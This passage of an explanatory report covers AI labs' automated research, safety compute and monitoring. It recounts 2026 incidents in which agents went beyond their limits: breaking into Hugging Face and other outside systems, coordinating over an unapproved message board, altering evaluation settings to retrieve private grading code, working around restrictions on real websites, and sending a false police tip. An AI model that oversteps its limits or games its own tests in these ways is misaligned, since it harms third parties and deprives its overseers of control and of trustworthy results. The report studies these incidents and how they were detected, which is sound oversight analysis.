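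Anthropic measured how it divided its computing between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. It warned that the split is a poor guide to its effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model. METR had planned to verify how much computing went to safety, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, the check was dropped partway through the assessment.

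Anthropic has also published its automation levels only as totals. If all 378 narrow categories counted equally, 26 per cent would be about 98 of them. Those 98 could be scattered across the company, with people doing the steps in between, or they could include every step in one line of research, which agents would then already be running from start to finish. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that companies publish the level for each category, and California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making similar reports compulsory.

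It is also unclear which decisions the companies have promised never to delegate. Anthropic is considering requiring people to approve certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but it has not said which decisions. Epoch AI's list of research tasks would not settle the question. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power, but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

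### When agents exceeded their limits

In several incidents in 2026, agents acted without authorisation. Pistillo and colleagues list cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These case reports show that such actions are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often they happen. Several came from cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can attack computers, and agents in those tests are more likely to break into something than agents doing ordinary research.

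The largest incident involved OpenAI. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August).

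The agents exceeded their limits inside OpenAI too. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* quotes OpenAI's account of 19 July, when five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code. If agents can change their own test, the company can no longer learn much about them from a good score.

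OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR concluded that it seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, and less at stealing the answers. This suggests that the agents were pursuing a high score in a way OpenAI had not intended, much as Wiener would have expected from a badly stated purpose. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. METR's explanation and California's allegation could both be right, since a company can foresee that agents will pursue a high score.

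OpenAI gave exact times for a separate incident in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. People were able to withdraw the agent's authority, but most of the delay came after the review began, so faster monitors would not have helped much. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole interval from the agent's action to the repair, because an agent can keep working until somebody stops it.

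Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access that Anthropic never intended. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company also faulted the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done in these four cases. The four do not include a separate case that British government testers reported.

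Apollo's interpretation is more alarming. Pistillo and colleagues call the year's incidents the first real cases of "bounded" loss of control, meaning events that could do great damage but that people can still contain. They also attribute attempts to break into government websites and other companies to misaligned agents, whose aims differ from what their developers intended. Anthropic agrees that its models' behaviour was misaligned. But an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation requires a different remedy from one that knows its target is real and wants to deceive its developer. A correct network setting would have prevented the first kind of break-in, but might only have delayed the second.

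Anthropic was slow to notice some less dramatic cases. On 9 October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some American government sites. These happened during evaluations and internal work, and in most of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police still called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

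These cases are some evidence for control by superior ability, because the agents got past limits people had set. But getting past a limit is easier than defeating people who are trying to stop the agent. In the incident for which OpenAI gave times, staff stopped the agent's run.

Anthropic called the effects of the website incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was fairly easy, since the company could test models offline or postpone the tests. Withdrawing the agents that write more than 90 per cent of its code would be much harder, particularly while its competitors kept theirs.
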